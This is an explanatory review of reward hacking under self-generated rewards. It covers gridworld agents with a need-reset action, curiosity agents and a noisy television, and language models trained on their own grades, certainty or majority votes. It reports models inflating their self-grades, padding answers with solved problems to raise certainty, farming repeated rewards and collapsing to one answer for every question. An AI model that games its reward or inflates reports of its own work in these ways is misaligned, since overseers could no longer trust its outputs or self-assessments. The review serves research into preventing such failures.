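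The two proposals conflict less if we use them for different purposes. We can use the water level to judge whether the cauldron is full, and the broom's beliefs to help judge whether it reported honestly. If a faulty gauge leads the broom to believe the cauldron is full, it has made an honest mistake and needs a better gauge. A reward based only on the water level and the broom's message would treat this mistake the same as a lie, where the broom says "full" but knows the cauldron is half empty.

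Byrnes's case for this is theoretical. It rests on an argument about what training would strengthen and on his own hypotheses about the brain. It mainly concerns a kind of brain-like AI that nobody has invented yet, but he thinks it would apply equally to language models whose abilities came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning instead of from imitating human text.

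## A gridworld agent that could satisfy its own needs

A designer can also reward an agent whenever one of its needs falls, so that an agent with no needs left has no more reward to earn. This seems to suit a bounded job much better than the spell on Mickey's broom. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained small agents on this kind of reward and gave some of them an action that set all their needs to zero. Almost all of those agents failed to learn their task, although solving it would have earned them about twice as much reward.

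### Reward as relief

The idea comes from biology, where *homeostasis* means keeping the body's internal conditions steady. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes an animal by quantities such as its temperature and blood sugar, each with an ideal level called a *setpoint*. The animal's *drive* is the distance between its state and the setpoints, and the reward for eating or drinking is the amount by which the drive falls. Food is therefore more rewarding to a hungry animal, and a meal that goes far past the setpoint has a negative reward.

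Metoyer's agent has three needs: to explore, to grasp something and to open something. Each is a number between 0 and 1, and the setpoint is 0. The drive is the sum of their squares, and the reward on each step is the fall in drive:

$$D(h) = h_{\text{explore}}^2 + h_{\text{grasp}}^2 + h_{\text{open}}^2 \qquad\quad r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1})$$

Each of the three needs starts the episode at 0.5, so the starting drive is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The needs grow by a fixed amount on every step, which raises the drive and gives the agent a small negative reward. Seeing a new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking something up reduces the need to grasp to zero, and opening a door does the same for the need to open.

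The total reward over an episode has a ceiling. Writing D₀ for the starting drive, D₁ for the drive after one step and so on, three steps of reward add up to

$$(D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + (D_2 - D_3) = D_0 - D_3$$

Every drive in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last drives remain, however long the episode lasts. The last drive is a sum of squares and can't be negative, so the total can't exceed D₀, which is 0.75.

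With a discount γ the cancelling is incomplete. D₁ appears as −D₁ in the first reward and as +γD₁ in the second, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. The same happens at every later step, so for an episode of T steps

$$G = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\left(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-2} D_{T-1}\right) - \gamma^{T-1} D_T$$

Every term after D₀ is zero or negative, so the upper bound is still 0.75. Keramati and Gutkin had already derived nearly the same expression for animals that end at their setpoint. They used it to prove that maximizing discounted reward is equivalent to keeping the body as close as possible to its setpoints. This equivalence fails without discounting, because total reward then depends only on where the animal starts and ends. An animal could let its temperature drift dangerously and correct it later without losing any reward.

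This looked safe because a homeostatic agent can never get more than 0.75 by stalling, whereas an agent that earns a reward on every step can gain from it. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, a forum post on AI safety, argues that objectives an agent can satisfy are likely to be much safer than objectives it maximises, if they can be encoded robustly. Such an objective is bounded, and if it is also fairly easy to achieve, the agent has much less reason to seek power.

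Keramati and Gutkin's proof assumes that the animal judges its relief correctly, which they knew was a weak point because animals judge relief partly by taste. Animals want saccharin, for example, which is sweet but has no calories. They can also fail to recognize real relief. In an older experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulate, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach, though either would have quenched their thirst.

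An animal fooled by saccharin is still short of calories, and its body keeps registering the shortage. The needs of Metoyer's agent are only numbers, so if something sets its need to open doors to zero, the need is gone even if no door has opened.

### Two small worlds and a reset action

The worlds come from MiniGrid, a library of grid puzzles that run quickly on an ordinary computer. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. The agent sees its three needs and a seven-by-seven patch of the grid in front of it, and it has seven actions. Solving the task after *t* steps of a limit *T* earns a reward of 1 − 0.9*t*/*T*, which is nearly 1 for a quick solution and about 0.1 for one just before the limit. Failure earns no task reward. The agent trains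 on the sum of the task reward and the relief.

The seventh action, named "done", normally has no effect in either world. In some runs Metoyer changed it so that it reset all three needs to zero. Despite its name, it isn't a completion claim, because the episode carries on and the agent can press it again. The setup resembles the 1954 experiment behind the word "wireheading", in which a rat pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of its own brain. (Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers the delusion box a precise analogy to that experiment.)

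Pressing on the first step gives the agent the full reward of 0.75 and leaves almost nothing more to gain. If the needs grow by 1/160 per step and nothing else relieves them, each reaches 0.1 after 16 steps, which makes the drive 0.03. The agent has received rewards totalling −0.03 over those steps, so a second press only cancels that loss.

The agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm. PPO lets the agent act for a while, compares each action's outcome with what the agent predicted, and makes the better-than-predicted actions more likely, in small controlled changes. The difference between outcome and prediction is called the *advantage*. Many implementations rescale the advantages in each small batch of experience to a common size, which is called *normalisation*, and Metoyer ran DoorKey with and without it. Each setting had 20 agents with different random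 seeds, each trained for two million steps. An agent counted as having solved its world if it succeeded at least 90% of the time over the last tenth of training.

| World, need growth per step, normalisation | Solved with the reset action | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 1/160, on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/160, off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey, 1/40, on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
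| DoorKey, 1/40, off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, 1/160, on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, the totals were 2 of 80 compared with 71 of 80. Metoyer had expected 6 of the 20 KeyCorridor agents to succeed despite the reset action, but none did.

In DoorKey, with normalisation on, agents trained on the task reward alone solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs alone (at the slower growth) raised this to 20, but adding the reset action as well lowered it to 1. A satisfaction signal that the agent could fill for itself was therefore worse than no such signal. Metoyer restricts that claim to this one setting, because with normalisation off the task-only agents also solved nothing, so their success rate could not fall any further. However, KeyCorridor also supports the claim, since all 20 task-only agents solved it.

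### Solving paid better

In Metoyer's worlds, the agents do no better by pressing than by solving. This is surprising, because in most work on tampering the agent does better by tampering. Everitt and Hutter's agent, for example, does better by rigging its own sensor, and *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) works out the conditions under which the same is true of models that grade themselves.

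An agent that never solves the task can earn at most the 0.75 of relief. In a typical DoorKey layout, the shortest solution takes 17 steps. Pressing once and then walking to the goal earns the 0.75 plus a discounted task reward of about 0.82, for a total of roughly 1.55 after subtracting the regrowth of the needs. The best policy tampers only once or twice per episode and then solves the task.

Metoyer checked this by finding the shortest solutions to 200 layouts of each world and replaying them with the needs switched on. Wherever agents had trained with a reset action, the best solution found earned at least 1.462 on every layout. The trained DoorKey agents, replayed on the same layouts, earned about 0.69 to 0.72, less than half of the available reward.

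The check is limited because Metoyer ran it after the experiments had finished, on a sample of layouts, and the search covered the whole grid while the agents saw only a patch of it. An agent with such a narrow view might not do as well as the search. But the agents without a reset action had the same view, and the successful ones at this growth rate typically reached the DoorKey goal in about 20 steps, which is worth around 0.8 in discounted task reward before counting any relief. An agent with a reset action could have followed the same policy without ever resetting.

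So the designer's arithmetic was right, and the reward's best policy did what the designer wanted, but PPO didn't find it. The broom fails differently, because it does exactly what its utility function implies. The ceiling on relief provides a proof about the best policy, but doesn't show that a learning algorithm will find it.

### Nearly random

The typical DoorKey agent with a reset action ended training choosing its actions almost at random, so it goes too far to say that the agents "learned to tamper". A policy's *entropy* measures how evenly it spreads its choices, and its maximum with seven actions is 1.946. The typical agent's entropy at the end of training was between 1.84 and 1.94 with the reset action, depending on the setting, and between 0.07 and 1.14 without it.

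Nor did the agents all press the reset unusually often. Random choice would press it on 14.3% of steps. When the needs grew slowly, the agents pressed on 6.1% of steps with normalisation and 9.6% without it, both below chance. When the needs grew fast, the figures were 27.0% and 18.9%. The agents adjusted how often they pressed to how quickly the needs came back, but hardly learned anything else. They picked up the key in 73 to 92% of episodes and opened the door in only 14 to 17%, and the average episode ran nearly to the time limit. (By Metoyer's registered definition, all 80 agents were "tamperers", with at least one press per episode. A random policy makes about 91 presses in 640 steps, so the label means very little.)

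Their needs were still very low, with the drive averaging between 0.02 and 0.04, down from 0.75 at the start. Random pressing is enough to explain most of this. A policy that presses about once every seven steps lets each need climb to about 0.04 between presses, which gives a drive of about 0.006. The needs were so easy to satisfy that an agent which had learned nothing already got nearly all the available relief, although this ease was supposed to make bounded objectives safe.

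The reset action also made the needs a poor guide to the task. Without it, picking up the key for the first time reduces the need to grasp from about 0.5 to zero and gives a reward of about 0.25, which helps guide the agent toward the door. If the agent has just used the reset, the same pick-up gives almost no reward.

That explains why the needs stopped helping, but not why agents did worse with them than with the task reward alone. Metoyer suggests that the frequent small rewards for pressing outweighed the rare reward for reaching the goal, particularly when normalisation put both on the same scale. The training logs fit this account. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at some point, half of them within the first 27,344 steps. But of the 77 that reached it and ended up failing, only 7 showed signs of having partly learned the route before losing it, and the others never learned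 it. Metoyer had predicted that more agents would decline in this way.

Nobody has tested the explanation directly. If the explanation is right, turning normalisation off should help, but task-only agents also fail without normalisation, so the comparison can't test it. PPO also included a small bonus for keeping the policy random. Metoyer used only one value for this bonus, and says that, for agents stuck near maximum randomness, varying it is the most important change left to try.

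### Charging for each press

Metoyer then subtracted a penalty from the training reward each time the agent used the reset action. These runs used DoorKey with slow-growing needs and normalisation on.

| Price per press | Solved | Median share of steps spent pressing | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
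| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

Metoyer had predicted that with a penalty of 0.1 the agents would keep pressing and failing, and that perhaps 3 of 20 would solve the task. All 20 solved it, though they took longer to learn than agents with no reset action, and 7 still pressed at least once per episode.

The change comes somewhere between penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 per press, and Metoyer tried nothing in between. Rough arithmetic suggests why it might fall in that range. Over a long episode, a random policy makes about 14 presses after discounting. At 0.01 each, the penalties total 0.14, and the policy keeps most of the 0.75 it gets from relief. At 0.1 they total 1.43, about twice the value of the relief, so the random policy's return becomes negative and the agent has to find something better. Metoyer calculated that on a simplified grid, the best policy stops pressing at a penalty of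 only 0.0114. The learner may need a higher penalty because it starts from a random policy, which has to become unattractive first.

Penalizing effort works here because the agent has exactly one way to tamper and the designer knows what it is. It didn't work for the broom, which could hand the job to a helper whose effort nobody counted. A designer who knows the tampering action could usually remove it instead. A penalty is more useful when the same action has legitimate uses, but it doesn't block routes to the reward that the designer hasn't noticed.

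### Farming the key

The agents could also exploit the needs without altering them directly. An agent can drop the key and pick it up again, and each pick-up relieves the need to grasp. Metoyer calls this *farming*. It is reward hacking but not tampering, because the agent really does pick up the key and the needs record the event correctly. The designer's mistake was to reward the pick-up more than once.

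Farming appeared in runs without a reset action, and it depended heavily on how fast the needs grew. In DoorKey with normalisation on, no agent farmed when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 4 of 20 did at 1/60, 9 of 20 at 1/40, and 18 of 20 at 1/30. The farmers at 1/40 are the nine agents missing from the 11 of 20 in the results table above. With normalisation off, no agent farmed. In KeyCorridor, agents repeatedly picked up the key for a while, but almost all of them stopped, and every one solved the task.

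Farming didn't produce a good return either, because grabbing the key keeps one need low while the other two climb to their maximum. At a growth of 1/20, the farmers' discounted return averaged −0.94, while solving was worth at least 0.97 on every layout checked. Metoyer proposed that agents settle into farming before they first find the goal. If so, starting them in the goal room early in training should have prevented farming, but when Metoyer tried this, 10 of 20 agents still farmed.

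The ceiling on relief removes the incentive to farm, although some agents farm anyway. When a fixed bonus for every pick-up replaced relief, with no limit on the total and normalisation off, all 20 agents farmed it at about 297 pick-ups per episode. The farming brought in an average reward of 77 per episode, far more than the task could. Rewarding each event only once per episode stopped the farming, and all 20 agents trained that way solved the task.

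The regrowing needs that make the design homeostatic contributed little. Metoyer expected them to hurry the agents along, as a time penalty would, but agents whose needs never grew back learned slightly faster, if anything. The benefit came from rewarding the agents once for the key and once for the door.

### How much weight the result can bear

*Satisfied, Not Solving* is a single-author preprint that covers two tiny worlds and one learning algorithm, PPO, in essentially one configuration. Its main effect is too large to be luck, but it could still be specific to PPO with those settings. Because of a software bug, the agents also got no credit for opening doors during the first episode in each of the 16 copies of the world they trained in. The bug doesn't affect the proof of the ceiling, but Metoyer can't say how it affected the learning.

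Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of experiments from the second onward, and reports all of them. Of 23 hypotheses, 9 failed, including the prediction about a price of 0.1, the account of farming as a trap, and the idea that farming would carry over to KeyCorridor. Reporting these failures counts in the work's favour, but no outside service timestamped the predictions, so readers have to take Metoyer's word for when they were written. The predictions also didn't include the calculation that solving earns more reward. The code is public, and the registered experiments took about 13 hours on one desktop-class computer, so anyone who doubts the results can check them without much computing.

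### The noisy television

A curiosity-driven agent had run into a similar problem eight years earlier, in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018). A network predicts what the agent will see next, and the agent's reward is the size of the prediction error, so the agent seeks out what the network can't yet predict. In a nine-room maze with a reward only at the far end, PPO never found the goal without curiosity, but typically learned to reach it every time once curiosity was added.

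Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. The agent could never learn to predict the next channel, so it could always surprise itself by switching. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

As with the reset action, the agent controls a source of reward unrelated to the task. But the reward from surprise has no limit, because even a perfect predictor cannot predict a random channel, so the agent earns reward for as long as it keeps switching. If that reward is large enough, staying by the television is the best policy. The designer of a curious agent may therefore have to change the reward, whereas Metoyer's reward already favoured solving the task.

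*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and its earliest remedy to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, before the television example existed. The remedy was to reward the fall in prediction error over time instead of the error itself. Noise then stops producing reward, because the agent never gets better at predicting it. This reward has the same form as homeostatic reward, with surprise in place of hunger.

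*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) repeats the test on a grid where half of the squares show new random pixels at every visit. An agent using one of Schmidhuber's 1991 formulas ended with an average error of 7.11 on the learnable half, about the same as the unavoidable error on the random half. His other 1991 formula reduced the error on the learnable half to 2.94.

Neither formula covers an agent that can reset the quantity that determines its reward. Metoyer mentions, but hasn't tested, a novelty reward based on a memory that the agent can erase. Such an agent could repeatedly forget a room and be rewarded for discovering it again. Its total reward would have a limit only if the penalty for forgetting the room were as large as the reward for discovering it.

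## Language models rewarded by their own grades and confidence

Rewarding a language model with the grades it gives its own answers provides it with something close to Metoyer's reset action. Some popular training methods already come near this. Africa and Ting point to Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own output to produce training data. Other methods instead reward the model for being certain, or for giving the same answer several times. All of these are satisfaction signals, but some are much easier than others to raise without improving the answer.

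### Grades

Africa and Ting begin with the conditions under which tampering beats honest work. Rewards run from 0 to 1. In every state, the agent has an action that makes the observed reward 1 whatever the state of the task, while honest work earns at most *r* on average, where *r* is less than 1. An agent that always tampers collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can collect more. If it works honestly for one step and tampers from then on, it falls short by at least

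$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r$$

The discount cancels, so the agent gives up at least 1 − *r* in reward with each honest step, whatever its discount factor. A self-grade meets these conditions because the model writes an answer and then a number between 0 and 1 that becomes its reward, so a reward of 1 is always available. Metoyer's reset action didn't meet them, because pressing it again immediately earned almost nothing.

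The proof adds little to its assumptions, and it doesn't show that training will find the tampering policy. To test whether it does, Africa and Ting trained two fairly small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They scored the summaries by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

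| Arm | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The outside score |
| Honest | Yes | The outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's grade |

Inflation was largest on summaries. In the Selfgrade arm, the average grade exceeded the measured accuracy by about 0.92, compared with about 0.20 on film reviews. Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control arm, the same model reached about 0.20. (These are overlap scores, so 0.20 doesn't mean that four summaries in five were wrong.)

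Africa and Ting suggest that on an ambiguous task the model expects a low grade for honest work, which makes a guaranteed grade of 1 more attractive. But part of the difference arises because no grade can exceed 1. A model that is right 80% of the time can inflate its average grade by at most 0.20, while one that scores 0.05 can inflate it by up to 0.95.

The Honest arm separates the effect of the reward from ordinary overconfidence. A high grade earned nothing in that arm, yet grades for summaries were still about 0.55 too high. On the other two tasks, inflation was near zero or negative. Letting the grade set the reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92 inflation in summary grades. The remaining 0.55 isn't surprising, because the Honest arm didn't reward accurate grades either.

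Mistral maintained an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic in the Selfgrade arm while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting read this as a sign that capable models may treat the task and the tampering as two sources of reward that add up. But a correct sum added no reward in that arm unless the grade also rose, so Mistral may simply have kept a skill it already had.

Results from two small models on three tasks can't establish how larger models would behave. A written grade is also unusually easy to change, since a model can put "1.0" after any answer, whereas certainty and agreement depend more on the answer itself.

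### Certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a measure called *self-certainty* as the only reward. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Self-certainty measures how far those probabilities are from being all equal, averaged over the answer:

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\left(V\,p_{ij}\right)$$

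Here *n* is the number of tokens in the answer, *V* is the vocabulary size, and *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability of token *j* at position *i*. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a percentage split of 25/25/25/25 scores 0, 70/10/10/10 scores 0.43, and 97/1/1/1 scores 2.08. The score is the same whichever token gets the 97%, so a model can raise it by becoming surer of a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues expected the score to help anyway, because models tend to be less certain when they lack the knowledge a question needs.

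All the runs used the same 7,500 competition mathematics problems and trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Only the reward changed between runs, so the results for one model, Qwen2.5-3B, allow a direct comparison with training on known answers. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

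| Reward | School word problems (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Known answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

The model improved in mathematics about three-quarters as much without seeing any answers as it did when trained with known answers. It also did better on programming, which wasn't part of its training. Zhao and colleagues think this is because self-certainty rewards the whole explanation, while a check on the final answer ignores the reasoning behind it.

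Zhao and colleagues also found that a model can raise its self-certainty score without answering correctly. When a frozen copy of the original model scored the answers, the model in training learned, after about 100 updates, to add a second problem that it had already solved to its answers. Self-certainty is an average over tokens, so a long stretch of easy text raises it even if the first answer is wrong. If 200 tokens average 10 and the model adds 200 more that average 20, the score rises to 15. The answers grew much longer and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the current model scored its own answers, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that updating the scorer along with the model prevents the exploit.

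### Gains that reverse

A moving scorer didn't prevent a slower decline. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained models on the same set of problems with self-certainty and two related rewards:

$$r_{\text{entropy}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i) \qquad\quad r_{\text{likelihood}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i(y_i)$$

Here *H*(*p*ᵢ) is the entropy of the model's probabilities at position *i*, and *y*ᵢ is the token it wrote there. The entropy reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one token at every position, and the likelihood reward is highest when every token the model wrote had a high probability. None of the formulas includes the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that training on either reward, or on self-certainty, reduces the policy's entropy.

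With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy on MATH500 changed as follows, in per cent:

| Updates | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4 | 58.7 | 59.1 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
| 20 | 58.3 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| 40 | 52.6 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| 60 | 49.6 | 56.3 | 51.8 | 53.4 | 65.6 |
| 80 | 45.4 | 53.2 | 52.2 | 49.6 | 67.0 |

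After eighty updates, which is fewer than one and a half passes through the training problems, four of the five models were worse than before training. One of the four, the Instruct model, had already learned to follow instructions and never improved on this test. The fifth model, which had extra mathematics in its earlier training, improved throughout.

The reversal is less general than the summary of *No Free Lunch* suggests. With the entropy reward, Qwen3-4B's MATH500 score rose from 59.1% to 78.8% over the same 80 updates, although its score on the harder AIME 2025 fell from 50.0% to 30.8%.

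The early gain for Qwen2.5-3B had little to do with mathematics. Before training, it gave 291 right answers on MATH500 but put 31 of them in the wrong format. After 20 updates it gave 289 right answers, and only one was in the wrong format. By 40 updates it was down to 261. (Zhang and colleagues give 235 in their text, but the counts in their own table show that this is the number of wrong answers.)

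They attribute the later decline to overconfidence. As training went on, most of the models used words such as "wait", "but" and "check" less often. In one example, Qwen3-1.7B has to find the remainder of a polynomial division, which is −13x + 3. Before training, the model finds this answer but keeps questioning it until it runs out of space, which is a missed completion. After 40 updates with the entropy reward, the model typically reasons briefly and stops, and it answers this problem correctly. After 80, it adds up five terms wrongly, answers −5x + 3 and stops without checking, which is a premature completion.

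### Five votes for a wrong answer

A *majority vote* uses the model's own answers as a substitute for the answer key. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning), sampled 64 answers to each question and treated the most common one as correct. An answer ŷ then earns

$$R(\hat{y}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y} \text{ matches the most common answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

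Suppose the model answers a question eight times and the right answer is 12. Five samples give 18, two give 12 and one gives 20. Under GRPO, the vote and the true answer produce these advantages:

| Answer | Samples | Reward from the vote | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (wrong) | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 12 (right) | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
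| 20 (wrong) | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

The vote makes 18 more likely and penalizes 12 and 20 equally. Next time this question comes up, 18 will probably win by a larger margin. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, this kind of training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is right.

If the five matching samples had been right, the vote would have given the same rewards as the answer key. Voting therefore helps on questions where the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, because training makes the model's most common answer more frequent. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on test questions without their answers, and its score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500 it rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, close to what the same model reached by training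 on the true answers to those questions. On graduate-level science questions it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

In one run with a smaller model, average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above that of the original model's majority answers, so a single round of voting can't explain the whole gain. Zuo and colleagues explain that the votes improve as the model does, so later labels are better than early ones.

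Voting can produce mostly correct rewards even when the most common answer is usually wrong. On AIME 2024, the most common answer was right on only 37% of questions at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of all answers, and most of the others were also wrong and correctly received a reward of 0. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If all rewards are correct on 37% of questions and about 83% are correct on the rest, about 90% are correct overall.

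However, that 92% makes the method look better than it is. When only two of eight answers match and both are wrong, each gets an advantage of +1.73, while the other six get −0.58. Even if all six rewards of zero are correct, training makes only a wrong answer more likely.

### One answer to every question

A model rewarded for agreement among its own samples can also earn the full reward by ignoring the question. If every sample ends in "1" whatever the problem, the samples all agree.

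*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers and the other for matching known answers. When trained on two sets of competition problems, the voting model matched the other's peak accuracy on held-out tests. On DAPO, a larger and harder set of 17,398 problems, its accuracy rose at a similar rate but peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while the model trained on known answers kept improving. The voting model's peak was about 75% of the other's final accuracy. Its collapse coincided with a sudden jump in the voting reward. By then, the voting model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

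Zuo and colleagues had described majority voting as a way to mitigate reward hacking. The size of the training set may explain the disagreement, since AIME 2024 has only 30 questions. Shafayat and colleagues trained on those questions too and saw no collapse. They suggest that the model quickly settles on one answer to each question, after which all its samples earn the same reward and training no longer changes the model. With thousands of fresh questions, training continues to reward matching answers, and the model can easily earn that reward by giving the same answer to every question. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) likewise reports early success and later collapse, and finds that small datasets prevent the collapse.

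Shafayat and colleagues also prevented the collapse by taking the votes once, from the original model, and never updating them. This gives each question a fixed label that accepts only one answer, so the model can't change the label or satisfy it with other text. In Zhao and colleagues' work, the model exploited a frozen scorer but not a moving one. The frozen scorer measured certainty and accepted any text, so the model could search for text that scored well.

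Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that a fixed wrong label does less damage than one that changes. They replaced some of the true answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, but Llama models got worse once half were wrong.

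The same work is the best check so far on the earlier claims, because it compares known answers, self-certainty and majority voting across several models and subjects. Self-certainty ended in collapse in every setting. Voting helped only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, and one general model improved at first but collapsed after 500 updates. This makes the first round of results look less general, since much of it came from Qwen models. Rahman and colleagues also cite earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes matched true ones, so a gain alone doesn't prove that the reward carried useful information. (Random rewards did make performance collapse when Zhao and colleagues tried them.)

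Training before reinforcement learning made a large difference. A small Llama model that had failed with majority voting improved after Rahman and colleagues first trained it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematics and then on worked solutions with the reasoning written out. The same preparation with the reasoning removed didn't help. Voting seems to strengthen only abilities a model already has.

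Other recent proposals try to make the votes more reliable. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with an outside tool before they can win. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a winner only when agreement is strong, and also uses negative labels to rule answers out. A stricter threshold would reject a weak plurality, but only a threshold above five out of eight would reject the 18 in the example. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a formal account of when such labels are reliable.

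### Training without an answer key

These signals are attractive because answer keys are expensive and often don't exist. Voting requires no extra computation if the algorithm already samples many answers. A gain that lasts only a few hundred updates is still useful if training stops before it disappears.

Voting needs answers that a program can match, so in this form it can't be used on essays or summaries, whereas self-certainty can score any text. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, training on self-certainty raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of following open-ended instructions, from 3.72 to 7.10, slightly above the 6.91 from training on known answers. But another language model judged that test, and most of the other evidence comes from mathematics and code, where outside checks are available. Africa and Ting found the most grade inflation on summaries, where a checker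 is hard to write, although a written grade is easier to raise than certainty.

The voting reward keeps rising while accuracy falls, so stopping training in time requires some outside information. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems, and used the known answers to find when accuracy peaked. At that point the model was also close to its best on their other tests, so a small set of known answers was enough to decide when to stop a much larger training run.

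## Reasoning models and the decision to stop thinking

A language model also has to decide when to stop within a single answer. In the polynomial example, Qwen3-1.7B stopped too late at first and too soon later in training. The length of a model's reasoning is an effort signal. Early networks that chose how long to compute, which predate today's reasoning models, already gave reasons to doubt that a long stretch of reasoning means the model has solved the problem.

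### The halting unit

Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry an internal state from each item to the next. An ordinary one updates its state once per item, however hard the item is. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) lets the network repeat its update on the same item and adds a *halting unit*, an extra output that produces a number between 0 and 1 after each update. The network moves to the next item once the sum of these numbers reaches 0.99.

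Suppose the halting unit produces 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5:

| Update | Halting value | Running total | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

The total passes 0.99 on the fourth update, so the network stops there. Its output is a weighted average of the four intermediate outputs. The last weight is 0.2, the remainder needed to make the weights sum to 1. Averaging makes the output change smoothly with the halting values, so ordinary training can adjust those values.

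Without a penalty on computation, the network tends to keep updating for as long as it can, which postpones its errors. Graves therefore added τ(*N* + *R*) to the training loss, where *N* is the number of updates, *R* is the remainder and τ sets the size of the penalty. In this example, *N* is 4 and *R* is 0.2, so the penalty is 4.2τ. Because *N* changes only in jumps, it is treated as constant during training, which instead reduces *R* by raising the earlier halting values. If the third value rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the remainder falls to 0.1. If it reaches 0.59, the network stops after three updates.

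On one task, the network had to decide whether a list of up to 64 bits contained an odd number of ones. Without extra updates it was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the penalty on extra updates was 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%, and the better networks made more updates when there were more bits. On a sorting task, extra updates cut the error from around 12% to around 6%, but the best networks needed about nine times as much computation.

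The number of updates was an unreliable guide even to difficulty. Some networks made more than ten updates to evaluate a single logic gate, the easiest input in the task. A network predicting Wikipedia text made no extra updates for random ID numbers, which are very hard to predict but don't get easier with more computation. The halting unit learns from errors during training, but afterwards it depends only on the network's internal state and does not check the answer.

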